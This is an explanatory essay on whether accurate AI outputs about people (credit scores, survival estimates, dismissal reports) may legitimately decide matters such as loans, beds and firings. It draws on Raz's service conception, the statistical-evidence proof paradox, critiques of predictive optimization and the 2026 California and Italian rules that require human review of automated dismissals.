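# Whether accurate AI outputs can legitimately settle decisions about people

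## Being right and being entitled to decide

Banks, hospitals, courts and employers use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to produce statements about people, such as how likely a borrower is to repay, which patient is in greater danger, or whether a worker broke a rule. Much of the public argument about these systems concerns their mistakes. A separate question is whether even a correct statement about a person may determine what happens to that person, and who, if anyone, has the right to let it. This question predates computers. A bystander in a courtroom may know the right verdict but has no authority to deliver it.

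Three invented cases make it concrete.

A man makes a valid will leaving his estate to his sister. He later wants his carer to inherit instead, but dies without changing the will. His executor has an accurate AI output describing what he wanted, but its accuracy doesn't settle whether the executor, or anyone else, may pay the carer when the will names the sister.

Two patients need the one free bed in an intensive-care unit, and a model correctly estimates how likely each is to survive. Someone still has to choose whether the bed goes to the patient more likely to survive, the one who arrived first, or the one who would die sooner without it.

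A company's AI system correctly reports that an employee broke a rule, and the rule allows the company to dismiss her. The company may also warn her or let the matter pass, and the report doesn't determine which of the three will happen or whose choice it is.

Here, an output is anything an AI system produces about a person, such as a statement, score, ranking or recommendation. A statement of fact is accurate if it is true. A prediction is accurate if it is better than the available alternatives and well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 70 in 100 patients given a 70 per cent chance of survival do survive. An output settles a decision when it determines what people will do, with no further judgment needed. Standing is the entitlement to have one's word settle a given decision. In all three cases the model is accurate, but who has standing remains open.

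### Four roles for one report

An organisation can use the same output in very different ways. The wording of the report in the dismissal case, "this employee broke this rule on this date", could stay the same in each.

If the report serves as evidence, it goes into a file with the shift records and the employee's own explanation. A manager reads the file and decides what to do, and she can keep the employee even if she believes everything in the report.

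The report becomes advice if the company's procedure treats a confirmed breach as a recommendation to dismiss. The manager now has a recommendation as well as a fact, and she may feel some pressure to explain herself if she goes against it. But if she does nothing, the employee still has a job.

When dismissal is the default, leaving the notice in a drawer has the opposite effect. A confirmed breach now ends the employment on Friday unless a manager cancels the dismissal first. The manager can formally keep the employee just as easily as before, but the employee now loses the job if the manager does nothing. A manager who gets two hundred such notices a week, with an hour to read them, has very little power left.

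When the report is the final determination, no manager gets a notice. The report triggers the termination letter, and the employee's access card stops working. The output settles the decision by itself only in this case, though a default that nobody ever overrides has nearly the same effect.

The report is equally true in all four arrangements, so an audit of its accuracy would give the same result for each. The arrangements differ in what a person has to do for the employee to go or stay.

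A real dismissal in August 2026 closely resembled the invented one. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, had put an agent called Luna in charge of a shop in San Francisco. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), an employee was late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy that required a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and allowed termination for repeated lateness. The policy was no longer in Luna's memory, and Luna found it only when the company prompted a search.

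No one seems to have doubted the lateness or the rule. IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts* reports that Luna first recommended a formal warning, and recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs asked it to think harder about whether the employee suited the job. Luna thus made two different recommendations from the same attendance record within a short time.

The role of Luna's output is hard to classify. KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* describes Luna as making the decision, which would make the output a final determination. In The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), the output was advice. Luna recommended parting ways, and humans at Andon Labs, the employee's legal employer, reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. But a co-founder, Lukas Petersson, also said that the lab would step in over an illegal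 or unethical decision, which sounds more like a default, where the agent's choice takes effect unless someone intervenes. Advice fits the reported facts best, since humans had to carry out the dismissal, though the lab had gone some way to elicit that advice.

Legislators have started to distinguish between the roles an AI output can play in a decision. On 30 September 2026 California's governor signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. The National Law Review's *California Now Requires Human Review of AI Firing Decisions* explains that employers may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss anyone, so an output cannot be the final determination. An employer that relies primarily on an output must have a human corroborate the decision, using the same data or other relevant information, and must tell the employee so. Crowell &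 Moring's *California's "No Robo Bosses Act" Is Now Law* (2026) adds that rubber-stamping will not satisfy the act, so employers cannot accept an output by default without reviewing it. It also notes that the act does not define what it means to rely "primarily" on a system. For now, it is therefore unclear when an output counts as more than evidence.

### Legitimacy, belief and law

Philosophers call the moral side of this legitimacy. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, treat it as a relation between decision-makers, who hold and use power, and decision subjects, the people they decide about. Power here means the ability to make unilateral decisions that affect other people's interests. It is legitimate when it is morally permissible for that decision-maker to hold it over those subjects.

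They follow the philosopher Seth Lazar in dividing the evaluation of power into questions about who holds it, how the holder uses it, and for what ends. Accuracy belongs under "how". The authority to set someone's bail is a question about "who". Magistrate Smith has that authority, and Joe does not gain it by accurately predicting which defendants will turn up for trial. They also give the example of a friend who spends impulsively and likes risky investments. Even if you cared about her welfare and would manage her money better than she does, you would have no right to take control of it.

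Not every automated decision needs a new moral justification. Stone and Mittelstadt assume that a company's lawful power to hire and fire is already legitimate. They think a new justification is needed when automation changes who holds the power or what the power is. For instance, when courts began to use a pretrial risk tool called COMPAS, the firm that built it gained influence over detention that had belonged to the state. A company arguably makes a similar change when its dismissal report starts to decide who is fired instead of informing the manager's decision, even though the same name appears on the termination letter.

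Perceived legitimacy, people's belief that a power is legitimate, is different from legitimacy itself. The concept comes from the German sociologist Max Weber, who held that every system of authority rests on a belief in its rightfulness among those who obey. Social scientists have good reason to study that belief, because it affects whether people comply, and some run experiments on how it changes when a machine decides. But the belief can be mistaken. Stone and Mittelstadt point to Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron, which the public regarded as upstanding until their misconduct came out. They suspect that people are more likely to make this mistake about automated systems than about most institutions, because a computed score looks objective and people stop questioning what they deal with every day.

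In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) explicitly uses "legitimacy" to mean what this report calls perceived legitimacy. He argues that good performance does not secure it, because people also ask whether someone exercises power under rules they recognise, for reasons they can follow, and with some way to object. Even if he is entirely right about what publics accept, that does not settle what they ought to accept.

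Legality, the third notion, is conformity with valid law. Power can be legal without being morally legitimate. The standard example is apartheid South Africa, where the courts applied laws that were valid within the regime's own legal system, although the regime had no right to rule. Stone and Mittelstadt add that the state was justified in enforcing the law against murder, because somebody had to, but its power was still illegitimate. A good reason for a particular use of power therefore doesn't establish a right to hold that power, so a hospital or an employer that defends an automated decision by its results has not yet shown that it was entitled to decide.

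A practice can also be legal without the public believing it is legitimate. Social media companies have mostly set their rules on speech within the law, but Abiri describes how the public came to doubt that a handful of firms should be setting them. The law can change overnight, while morality presumably does not. SB 947 will forbid wholly automated dismissals from 1 July 2027, but if such a dismissal wrongs an employee that day, it is hard to see why it would not have done so the day before.

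### The doctor and the judge

Authority can be epistemic or practical. A doctor who tells a patient that a growth is malignant has epistemic authority, which means the patient has good reason to believe her. He may believe her completely and still refuse the operation. A judge who orders a debtor to pay has practical authority, the power to give people binding reasons to act. The debtor must pay even if the judge got the law wrong, until a higher court reverses the order.

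A lawyer in the public gallery may be better than the judge and right about the case, but her view binds nobody. The judge's power comes from holding office, and in some legal systems it matters a great deal how she came to hold it. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the German constitutional rule that only officials whose appointment can be traced, step by step, to a parliamentary decision may exercise sovereign powers. The rule allows exceptions, for example where a private body has superior expertise, but each exception needs an explicit justification. Under this rule, expertise can be a reason to grant power, but someone still has to grant it.

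An accurate AI output is a strong candidate for epistemic authority. The doctor in the bed case may have excellent grounds to believe the survival estimates, as may the executor to believe the report about the carer. But if they conclude "so the bed is his" or "so the estate is hers", they treat a source of belief as if it also had the authority to decide.

### Why the question grows as systems improve

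Objections based on error weaken as errors become rarer, and in some settings comparison with people already weakens them. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes experiments by the law professor Eric Posner and his collaborators in which sympathy for a defendant swayed human judges at the margins, while AI models disregarded it and followed the law. In a harder case, the human judges reached inconsistent outcomes and occasionally made factual or legal mistakes. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, sees the same problem with error-based objections in education, and avoids it by imagining a system that carries out every specified task flawlessly but has no authority over purposes and no responsibility for results. Because Yao stipulates that lack of authority, the thought experiment separates accuracy from authority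 without proving that accuracy could never confer it. Objections that a system lacks the standing to decide do not weaken in the same way as accuracy improves. If the executor has no right to pay the carer on a model's word, a model twice as good at reading the dead man's wishes does not supply that right, unless doing better is part of what gives anyone a right to direct others. Joseph Raz's theory of authority suggests that it is, but David Estlund rejects the inference from expertise to rule.

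As AI outputs become more accurate, organizations also face more pressure to treat them as final decisions rather than evidence, because a reviewer who almost never finds a mistake starts to look like an unnecessary expense. When Andon Labs opened its shop, it said, as blooloop reported, "No one’s livelihood depends on an AI’s judgment alone. For now." The company expected that humans would not be able to stay in the loop as such experiments continued.

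The new employment laws do not fit neatly under either kind of objection. The National Law Review defends California's act on the ground that automated systems make mistakes and show bias, but the ban on sole reliance applies equally to a system that does neither. The duty to corroborate is closer to a check for error, which a perfect system would presumably always pass. Italy has gone further. Under a decree of 7 October 2026, as summarised in the Legal 500's *AI At Workplace* (2026), an employer may not base a final decision to dismiss solely on automated processing, and a dismissal that breaks this rule is void. On that summary, the dismissal is void even if the employee did what the system reported. The decree exempts the selection of job candidates, however, so an employer may still let a machine reject applicants, whose livelihoods are also at stake.

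### Six conditions

Whether an accurate output may settle a decision depends on more than one thing, and the will, the bed and the dismissal do not all turn on the same one. Six conditions matter most:

- Consent: did the decision subject, knowing enough and free to refuse, agree to let the output decide?
- Role: does the decision belong to a particular position, such as executor, doctor on duty or manager, and who holds it?
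- Competence: can the decision-maker judge the matter well? (The legal power to judge it is jurisdiction, and people can have either without the other.)
- Currency: does the information still hold at the moment of the decision, or has the person changed his mind since?
- Contestability: can the decision subject really challenge the decision and get it changed?
- Accountability: is there an identifiable party who must give reasons for the decision and bear its consequences?

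## What an accurate output establishes and what it leaves undecided

An accurate output can partly settle a decision. How much it settles depends on what "accurate" means, because people use the word for a true statement about one person, a well-calibrated probability, and a high success rate over many people.

### Three kinds of accuracy

The report in the dismissal case is accurate in that what it states is true, but a manager who believes it may still need other facts to judge what it means. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, gives an example from a system that assessed whether sick people should get a state-funded carer. One field was for foot problems. An assessor truthfully entered that a certain person had none, because the person was an amputee.

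A survival estimate of 70 per cent is hard to interpret for a single patient, because it is compatible with both survival and death. Calibration, the match between estimated and observed rates, is a property of a whole set of estimates. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) uses the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 1,542, or about 10.9 per cent, died. A model that gave every patient a 10.9 per cent chance of dying would be calibrated on those records, but it wouldn't help a doctor tell one patient's risk from another's. An equally well calibrated model that also used age, heart rate and blood tests might give one patient a 3 per cent chance and another 40 per cent. Two calibrated models can therefore give the same patient different numbers, because they compare him with different groups. The more detailed model is better for most purposes, but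 its number still describes how people like him have fared.

However much detail a prediction uses about a person, it still depends on what other people did. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe a skilled driver who pays more for insurance because he owns a red sports car. The insurer is right that such cars crash more often, but he is an exception. If he installs a device that records his driving, the insurer can compare him with a better-chosen group of drivers, but it will still judge him by what those drivers did. A calibrated estimate justifies a degree of confidence. A doctor who knows only that a patient has a 70 per cent chance of surviving should expect him to live, but should not be astonished if he dies.

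A success rate measures how often a procedure is right across many cases. Predicting that every patient in the pneumonia records would live would be right 89 per cent of the time but miss all 1,542 deaths. A more useful success rate gives a hospital a reason to choose one procedure over another, but it doesn't show whether the procedure is wrong about the next patient. A doctor who knows something about that patient that the procedure ignores may have good reason to depart from the procedure.

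### From a probability to a decision

Suppose a bank has a calibrated estimate that an applicant will default if she gets a loan, and call that probability p. Refusing someone who would have repaid is a mistake that costs C1. Lending to someone who defaults is a mistake that costs C2. Right decisions cost nothing. A refusal then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, because it is a mistake only if she would have repaid, and a loan has an expected cost of p × C2. The bank does better to refuse when

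(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2

Adding p × C1 to both sides gives C1 < p × (C1 + C2), and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the threshold above which the bank should refuse:

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

Suppose an applicant's probability of default is 0.30. If refusing someone who would repay costs the bank 1 and lending to someone who defaults costs it 4, the threshold for refusal is 0.20 and the bank should refuse her. (Lending has an expected cost of 1.2, and refusing 0.7.) If the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 0.50 and the bank should lend. Two banks could therefore use the same model, get the same correct figure for the same applicant, and make opposite decisions without either being wrong about her.

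Repayment records don't contain the costs of a bad loan or a wrong refusal, and the bank and the applicant will not agree on them. The bank loses its money on a bad loan, while the applicant bears most of the cost of a wrong refusal, C1. A bank that counts only its own lost interest will set C1 low and refuse many people. If it also counts what the loan is worth to the applicant, C1 rises, and so does the risk of default at which the bank refuses.

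A policy that looks like pure prediction can also hide a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues discuss a proposal by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues to reallocate hip and knee replacements under Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. A model predicts who will die between one and twelve months after surgery, too soon to benefit much. Giving the operations of the riskiest 10 per cent to lower-risk patients would avert 10,512 "futile" operations, but it would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would not have died in that period. Taking that group as a whole, the policy makes sense only if a futile operation is at least 3.7 times as bad as a wrongful postponement. It may be, but Wang and colleagues reply that nobody can say how many wrongful postponements are acceptable without asking the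 people affected.

The costs matter less as predictions improve. If p is 0 or 1, the decision is the same for every pair of costs, so a bank with perfect foresight would need no threshold. But some outcomes, such as spur-of-the-moment crimes, may be unpredictable, and a calibrated 0.30 may then be the best estimate anyone can get. Even with certainty, the bank could offer a smaller loan, an option the formula leaves out.

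### Predicting an outcome and changing it

The formula works only when p is the probability of the bad outcome if the decision-maker says yes. Past records often give a different probability.

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One program produced rules that a person could read. Caruana and colleagues recount that it produced a strange rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

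*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS conference abstract, reports that the project's doctors considered the rule and agreed that it was true of the records. Asthmatics probably noticed trouble with their breathing sooner and sought help faster, and hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A hospital that sent them home because of their low risk would have withdrawn the treatment that kept the risk low.

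The researchers gave up their most accurate models, neural networks, because of the asthma pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, but they worried that the networks might contain similar patterns that no one could see, for instance about pregnant women, who may also have received more aggressive care. They instead used logistic regression, a simpler method whose weights a person can read and change. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer readable model to one of the datasets, and asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, and the team suspected the same cause.

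Whether the model needs correcting depends on who is using it. In the talk slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls it a good model for health insurers that needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how many asthmatics will die under the care they normally get, and the model predicts that correctly. It doesn't predict what will happen to a particular asthmatic if he is sent home, which is what a doctor needs to know when deciding whether to admit him.

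The bed case can have the same gap. Suppose the model correctly gives patient A an 80 per cent chance of surviving with the bed and patient B a 50 per cent chance. Giving the bed to B would still save more lives on average if A has a 70 per cent chance without it and B only 10, because the expected number of survivors is 1.2 (0.7 + 0.5) if B gets it and 0.9 (0.8 + 0.1) if A does. Even a doctor who wanted only to save as many lives as possible would need all four numbers. Whether that should be her only aim depends on the rules for allocating scarce treatment.

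If hospitals had acted on the asthma rule, the harm would at least have shown up as deaths among patients with low predicted risk. Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, describe a case where the harm would stay hidden. An employment service predicts which newly unemployed workers will stay unemployed for a long time, and caseworkers have a limited number of places on training courses. "Hawks" want to withhold the best places from high-risk workers because they supposedly won't benefit. "Doves" want those workers to come first. If the hawks win, high-risk workers get no useful training and many of them stay unemployed, so the predictions come true and an audit would find the model accurate. Yet the two researchers had found in Swiss data that high-risk workers were less likely to get the most effective courses, although they stood to gain the most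 from them. Part of the trouble is that "this worker is at high risk" can mean that the worker will probably stay unemployed without help, as doves read it, or regardless of help, as hawks do.

Accuracy can be the wrong goal when predictions affect how people are treated. Zezulka and Genin imagine a forecaster who knows that doctors will act on her predictions and wants those predictions to come true. She could rate asthmatics as medium risk, so that they get only moderate care and their results match her forecast. Her predictions would be correct, but the patients would be worse off than they need to be.

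Their remedy is to predict what would happen to the person under each option. These predictions can reduce the disagreement as well as inform it. In the employment case, they think hawks and doves have no real disagreement, because putting high-risk workers first narrows the gender gap in re-employment without raising long-term unemployment overall. That was lucky, though. Where helping the worst-off makes the overall result worse, accurate predictions for every option would show by how much, and someone would still have to decide whether to accept that loss.

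### The gatecrasher and the blue bus

Courts and employers often have to decide what a person did, and many people resist using statistics for this, even accurate ones. Suppose 1,000 people attend an event and only ten of them bought tickets. The organiser sues John, who attended, with no other evidence against him. The probability that John sneaked in is 99 per cent, yet it seems wrong for a court to find against him. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made this gatecrasher example famous in the 1970s.

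*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) describes a bus that causes harm. A court may well hold the Blue Bus Company liable if a witness who is right about 70 per cent of the time identifies the bus as one of the company's. It typically won't if there is no witness but the company owns 70 per cent of the buses in the area, even though the chance of a wrong verdict is 30 per cent in both cases. This is known as the proof paradox. Courts are not entirely consistent about it. In 1980 a Michigan court held Hertz liable for damage by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo because Hertz owned 90 per cent of such trucks.

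One explanation appeals to causes. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), Thomson imagines a woman who swerves to avoid a weaving taxi and breaks both legs. She saw only that it was a taxi, and Red Cab runs most of the taxis in town. A witness who reports a red cab does so because the cab was red, but the size of Red Cab's fleet has no such causal connection with the accident. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Thomson concludes that a verdict based on the fleet figures alone would be unjust because it could be correct only by luck.

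Enoch and colleagues reject the causal theory of knowledge behind this account and propose a condition they call Sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the believer would probably not have held it if it were false. For example, someone whose lottery ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning does not know that it lost. If she reads the winning numbers in a newspaper, she does know, even if possible misprints mean the chance that she won is still one in a million. If she had won, the newspaper would probably have printed her numbers. The bus witness is like the newspaper, because she would probably have said something else if the bus had belonged to another company. But if John had been one of the ten who paid, the organiser's statistics would have been the same, and the court would still have found against him.

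They then deny that this gives courts a reason to care. They ask readers to choose between two systems of criminal courts for their children to live under. System A convicts only on evidence that meets the higher epistemic standard, while System B doesn't require such evidence but convicts fewer innocent people. Choosing A, they argue, would be a kind of fetishism. In their view, incentives justify the suspicion of statistics, an idea they take from the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico's work on character evidence. If John will lose in court whether or not he buys a ticket, the prospect of losing gives him no reason to buy one.

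Others doubt that the suspicion deserves any defence. In *The Trouble with Statistical Evidence*, a reply to Thomson, Schmalbeck finds her main argument unconvincing and probably wrong, though he is far from sure. The best argument on this side is that the witness's testimony is statistical evidence too. Of every hundred buses she identifies as Blue Bus vehicles, about thirty belong to someone else, and a company that pays because of her error is no better off than one that pays because of its market share. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) reaches a related conclusion, that epistemic worries unconnected with accuracy do not straightforwardly justify a legal ban on such evidence. Scholars also dispute which epistemic property matters. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend their account against Michael Pardo, who prefers safety, roughly the requirement that a belief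 could not easily have been false.

If the statistics are more accurate, the incentive argument seems the stronger of the two defences, and it matters much more for some AI outputs than for others. Suppose the report in the dismissal case draws on the employee's own clock-in times. If she had come to work on time, those times would have been different, so the report is sensitive. But suppose a model gives a 99 per cent chance that she broke the rule, because 99 per cent of workers with her commute and contract did. She is then in John's position. If the company dismisses everyone who fits that profile, being punctual no longer protects anyone's job, so the rule gives nobody a reason to be on time.

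The paradox does not arise in the bed case, because nobody accuses either patient of anything and doctors act on statistics every day. It returns when a model infers what an unconscious patient wants from what similar patients wanted, but that belongs with the problem of changes of mind. The paradox also disappears for a system that would have given the right answer whichever way the facts had gone, because such a system meets the Sensitivity condition by definition.

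### What "Against Predictive Optimization" would still object to

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish three forms of automation by how a system gets its rule, and accuracy means something different in each.

A benefits agency may use software to apply rules that officials have already written. The outputs are accurate if the software applies the rules correctly, and any claim they have to authority comes from those rules. But where the rules are vague, programmers may fill the gaps themselves and so make policy without authorisation.

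A school may train software on essays that teachers have marked, so that it gives new essays the marks teachers would have given. The software's accuracy is how closely its marks match the teachers'. It can come close to their marks by rewarding sophisticated vocabulary, which tends to go with good writing, without checking whether the essay makes sense.

A college may have no earlier rule or judgement that it wants to copy. It picks an outcome, such as first-year grades, uses machine learning to find whatever predicts that outcome, and admits the applicants with the highest predictions. In traditional admissions, people argue about how much weight to give achievement, character or need. Here the data determine the weights, so people argue mainly about which outcome to predict.

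Wang and colleagues call this last form predictive optimization when it concerns individuals. They define it as using machine learning to predict a future outcome and making decisions about individuals based on those predictions. COMPAS, the pretrial risk tool, fits this definition, but software that predicts where police should patrol does not, because its predictions concern places.

*Against Predictive Optimization* examines eight tools, including ones for hiring, lending and investigating child abuse. The researchers chose them from 47 possible examples, which they found by reading 387 news reports, papers, web pages and descriptions of modelling contests. They checked each tool against seven critiques and found at least partial evidence for every critique in every tool. They conclude that predictive optimization is presumptively illegitimate, meaning that developers and decision-makers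 must justify a system before using it, and they supply 27 questions for that purpose. The evidence is uneven, and for Velogica, a life insurance tool, it is partial or circumstantial on all seven critiques. The eight tools are also not a random sample, because the researchers picked consequential and well-documented systems. Their case against the whole category rests more on the argument that the flaws come from steps every such system shares than on these examples.

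They argue that these systems fall short of the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise. Much of their argument is therefore about error. The last column of the table is an inference from their argument that they do not draw themselves.

| Critique | Example | If every prediction were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Good predictions may not lead to good decisions | A student will drop out because she is moving to another city, so help with her studies does little | Survives |
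| The target differs from what people care about | Re-arrest stands in for crime, and healthcare costs for healthcare needs | Survives if the model is accurate only about the target |
| Training data differ from the place of use | Violent reoffending in some places is less than a tenth as common as in a tool's training data | Falls |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | COMPAS did no better than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice | Falls |
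| Performance differs between groups | When groups reoffend at different rates, a calibrated tool cannot give them equal false positive rates | Falls for errors, survives for unjust inequalities that the predictions reflect |
| Real chances to contest a decision cost too much | Defendants cannot correct the data about them in COMPAS | Falls for complaints about error, survives for other complaints |
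| People adapt to the measure | Ranking kidney patients by expected years of life after a transplant weakens their reason to look after their kidneys | Falls as a threat to accuracy, survives as a bad incentive |

The entry on groups is consistent with the impossibility theorem because a tool that never errs has no false positives in any group, so the false positive rates are equal at zero. A correct prediction can still reflect an injustice, as when people reoffend more often because they have had fewer chances to work.

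Wang and colleagues treat meeting the stated goals as only a minimum condition for legitimacy. Like Stone and Mittelstadt, they note that such systems can shift public authority to private developers. A perfect model would also shift it, perhaps more thoroughly, because fewer people would see a reason to object.

They also discuss the period when COVID-19 vaccines were scarce in the United States and health workers were among the first to get them. Health workers faced a high risk, but the researchers say they also deserved priority for their courage. A ranking by risk of death, however accurate, would have left out that second reason.

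Some laws exclude accurate predictors on purpose. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan cite research by Barbara Kiviat on the many US states that limit how much car insurers may consider "extraordinary life circumstances", such as the death of a spouse or child. A bereaved driver may run short of money and so be more likely to claim after a minor accident. An insurer can predict this correctly and still be barred from charging the driver more for it.

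## Whether better judgment gives a right to decide

An insurer in one of those states could complain that the law makes it decide worse than it otherwise would. Behind the complaint is a common idea, that whoever judges a matter best should decide it. Applied to an AI system, the reasoning goes like this:

1. People have reasons to act in some ways rather than others, whatever anybody tells them. A doctor, for instance, has reason to give scarce treatment to the right patient.
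2. If a source tracks those reasons better than a person does, she will act on them more reliably by following it.
3. Whoever or whatever best helps a person act on her reasons has authority over her.
4. An accurate AI system is the source that best helps her.
5. Therefore an accurate AI system has authority over her.

An AI system can be accurate about the facts without being right about what anyone has reason to do. The two banks, for example, could rightly make opposite decisions on the same correct estimate. So the argument works only for a system that is also right about what the person it advises ought to do. Even if such a system exists, showing that it helps a person does not yet show that it has authority over her. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gives the most influential defence of something like that inference.

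### Raz's service conception

In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asked what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. He answered that a legitimate authority serves the people it directs by helping them do what they already have reason to do, a view he called the service conception.

In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani (2021) gives the example of a yacht club whose board forbids inflatable toys in the marina. Under Raz's dependence thesis, the board should base its rules mainly on reasons the members already have, such as their interest in a well-run club, though it may sometimes consider its own administrative needs.

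Under the normal justification thesis, the board has authority over a member if she is likely to act better on her own reasons by accepting its rules as binding than by working everything out herself. The board probably knows more than she does about running a marina. Raz called the thesis "normal" because he thought this was the usual way to justify authority, though not the only one.

Under the independence condition, better judgment can give a right to decide only in matters where getting the answer right is more important than deciding for oneself. Few members care who decides about inflatable slides, but people care about choosing their own spouses, so even a matchmaking board with an excellent record would have no authority to choose for them.

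Under the pre-emption thesis, a legitimate rule replaces the reasons that the board has already considered. A member who would love an inflatable slide may not weigh her enjoyment against the rule, just as someone who loses a lawsuit may not reopen the case because he still finds his arguments convincing. But the board presumably never considered a child drowning in the marina, so its rule gives nobody a reason not to throw the child an inflatable ring.

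Treating an authority's directive as one strong reason among others can lead to more mistakes than always deferring to it, though it may seem more sensible. Suppose a doctor and an AI system disagree about 20 decisions, exactly one of the two is right each time, and the system is right in 15. If the doctor always defers, she gets 15 right. If she overrules the system in the eight cases where she feels surest and is right in three of them, she gets 13 right, because the system is right in ten of the other twelve. Overruling the system helps only if she can pick out cases in which she is right more than half the time.

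None of Raz's conditions requires the authority to be human. If the doctor acts better on her own reasons when she follows the system, and if getting the treatment right matters more than her choosing it herself, then the system seems to have authority over her. That authority would vary by person and subject. The system could bind a junior doctor on drug doses but not a specialist who judges doses better than it does, and it could not bind either of them on how to spend a weekend.

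An authority must also be able to communicate its directives, and people must be able to tell what those directives require without weighing the underlying reasons again. In *The Death of the Legal Author*, Rabanos and Spaić (2026) take these conditions from Raz and note that many theorists also expect an authority to have intentions. They argue that language models have none, but conclude that a text can be law without any intention behind it. In November 2023, a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, revealed that ChatGPT had written an act that the city council adopted. His prompt was 49 words long. Presumably, though, the act binds residents because the council voted for it, and would have bound them equally if the councillor had written it himself.

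Raz also thought that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Placani doubts that they always can. A person may have good reason to act as if the board were legitimate without having good reason to believe that it is. They may also have no common scale for comparing better results with the value of deciding for themselves.

Rost (2026) raises a related worry about systems far more capable than people in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. On Raz's account, people need not understand an authority's reasoning, but they must be able to assess its track record, and a large enough gap in ability may prevent that. The worry is more serious for a system that ranks patients by who ought to live than for one that predicts survival. People can check survival predictions by counting how many patients lived, even if they can't match the model's abilities, but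 there would be very little they could count to check the ranking.

Other philosophers tie legitimacy to results more generally. Stone and Mittelstadt group Raz with Richard Arneson and Christopher Heath Wellman as theorists who think power is legitimate if it achieves the right ends at least as well as any feasible alternative could. Arneson defended a "purely instrumental" account of democracy's legitimacy in 2003. On an instrumental view, a hospital could be entitled to let a system allocate beds simply because more of its patients would live. The view gives no special protection to deciding for oneself, although an instrumentalist may count it among the results worth having. The view is appealing because, when everyone agrees that a procedure leads to more deaths, it is hard to defend that procedure by pointing out who has always been in charge.

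Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that good results cannot fully explain why democratic decisions have authority. Such an explanation would have to show why democratic decisions are more likely to be sound than others, and he argues that Raz's account cannot show this. A voter whose candidate loses a fair election normally has reason to accept the winner, even if she is right that her candidate would have governed better.

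### The expert and the boss

David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone has authority over others because they know best. Peter (2019), in *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise*, quotes his question to the expert: "You may be correct, but what makes you boss?" Kenneth Himma similarly objects to Raz that being smarter than someone does not give you a right to tell her what to do. It may be sensible for her to obey you, but her reasons to obey don't by themselves give you a right to command.

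Stephen Darwall argues that better judgment alone does not give someone a right to decide. Suppose a financial expert tells you how to save for retirement, and you would do best if you treated her instructions as orders. You would still owe her no obedience, and she would have no right to hold you to account for spending the money. But if you were standing on her foot, she could demand that you move, and blame you if you didn't, without being an expert on anything. In Darwall's view, practical authority always includes the right to hold the other person to account, and knowledge alone never creates that right.

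Darwall allows that you may have a good reason to act as if the adviser were in charge, but he thinks it is the wrong kind of reason to put her in charge. *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority* (Star and Delmas, 2011) illustrates his point with rights. Even if protecting a supposed right would make everyone happier, Darwall thinks it would not follow that people have that right.

In one of Darwall's examples, an alarm clock plays a recording, "You must get out of bed now!", and its owner would do well to treat the recording as a binding order. If he goes back to sleep, he may regret it, but he has not defied anyone with a right to give him orders. Darwall thinks the same would be true if the man had hired a person to stand by the bed and give the order.

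In a similar case, a man in a cooking class ignores his teacher. Raz's answer is that the teacher knows more about cooking, but making one's own decisions is part of a good life, so the independence condition may not hold. Darwall changes the case so that the man wants only to cook as well as possible, and Darwall still finds that the teacher has no authority over him.

Star and Delmas side with Raz. They suspect that people hesitate over such cases because one adult seldom knows what is best for another. They think the teacher would have genuine authority over her student if she had complete knowledge of what was best for him and he had good reason to accept that she did. They see no reason to deny that the alarm clock would have authority too.

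Star and Delmas also imagine a stranger who has secretly collected highly accurate information about you and now tells you to change your life. Many people would say that he has no authority over you, but that a lifestyle coach you hired to tell you the same thing has some. Darwall could explain this difference by your agreement with the coach. Star and Delmas explain it by trust, because you have good grounds to trust the coach but none to trust the stranger. McBride (2011), in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, likewise finds that Raz's own reply to Darwall seems to depend on principles about knowledge.

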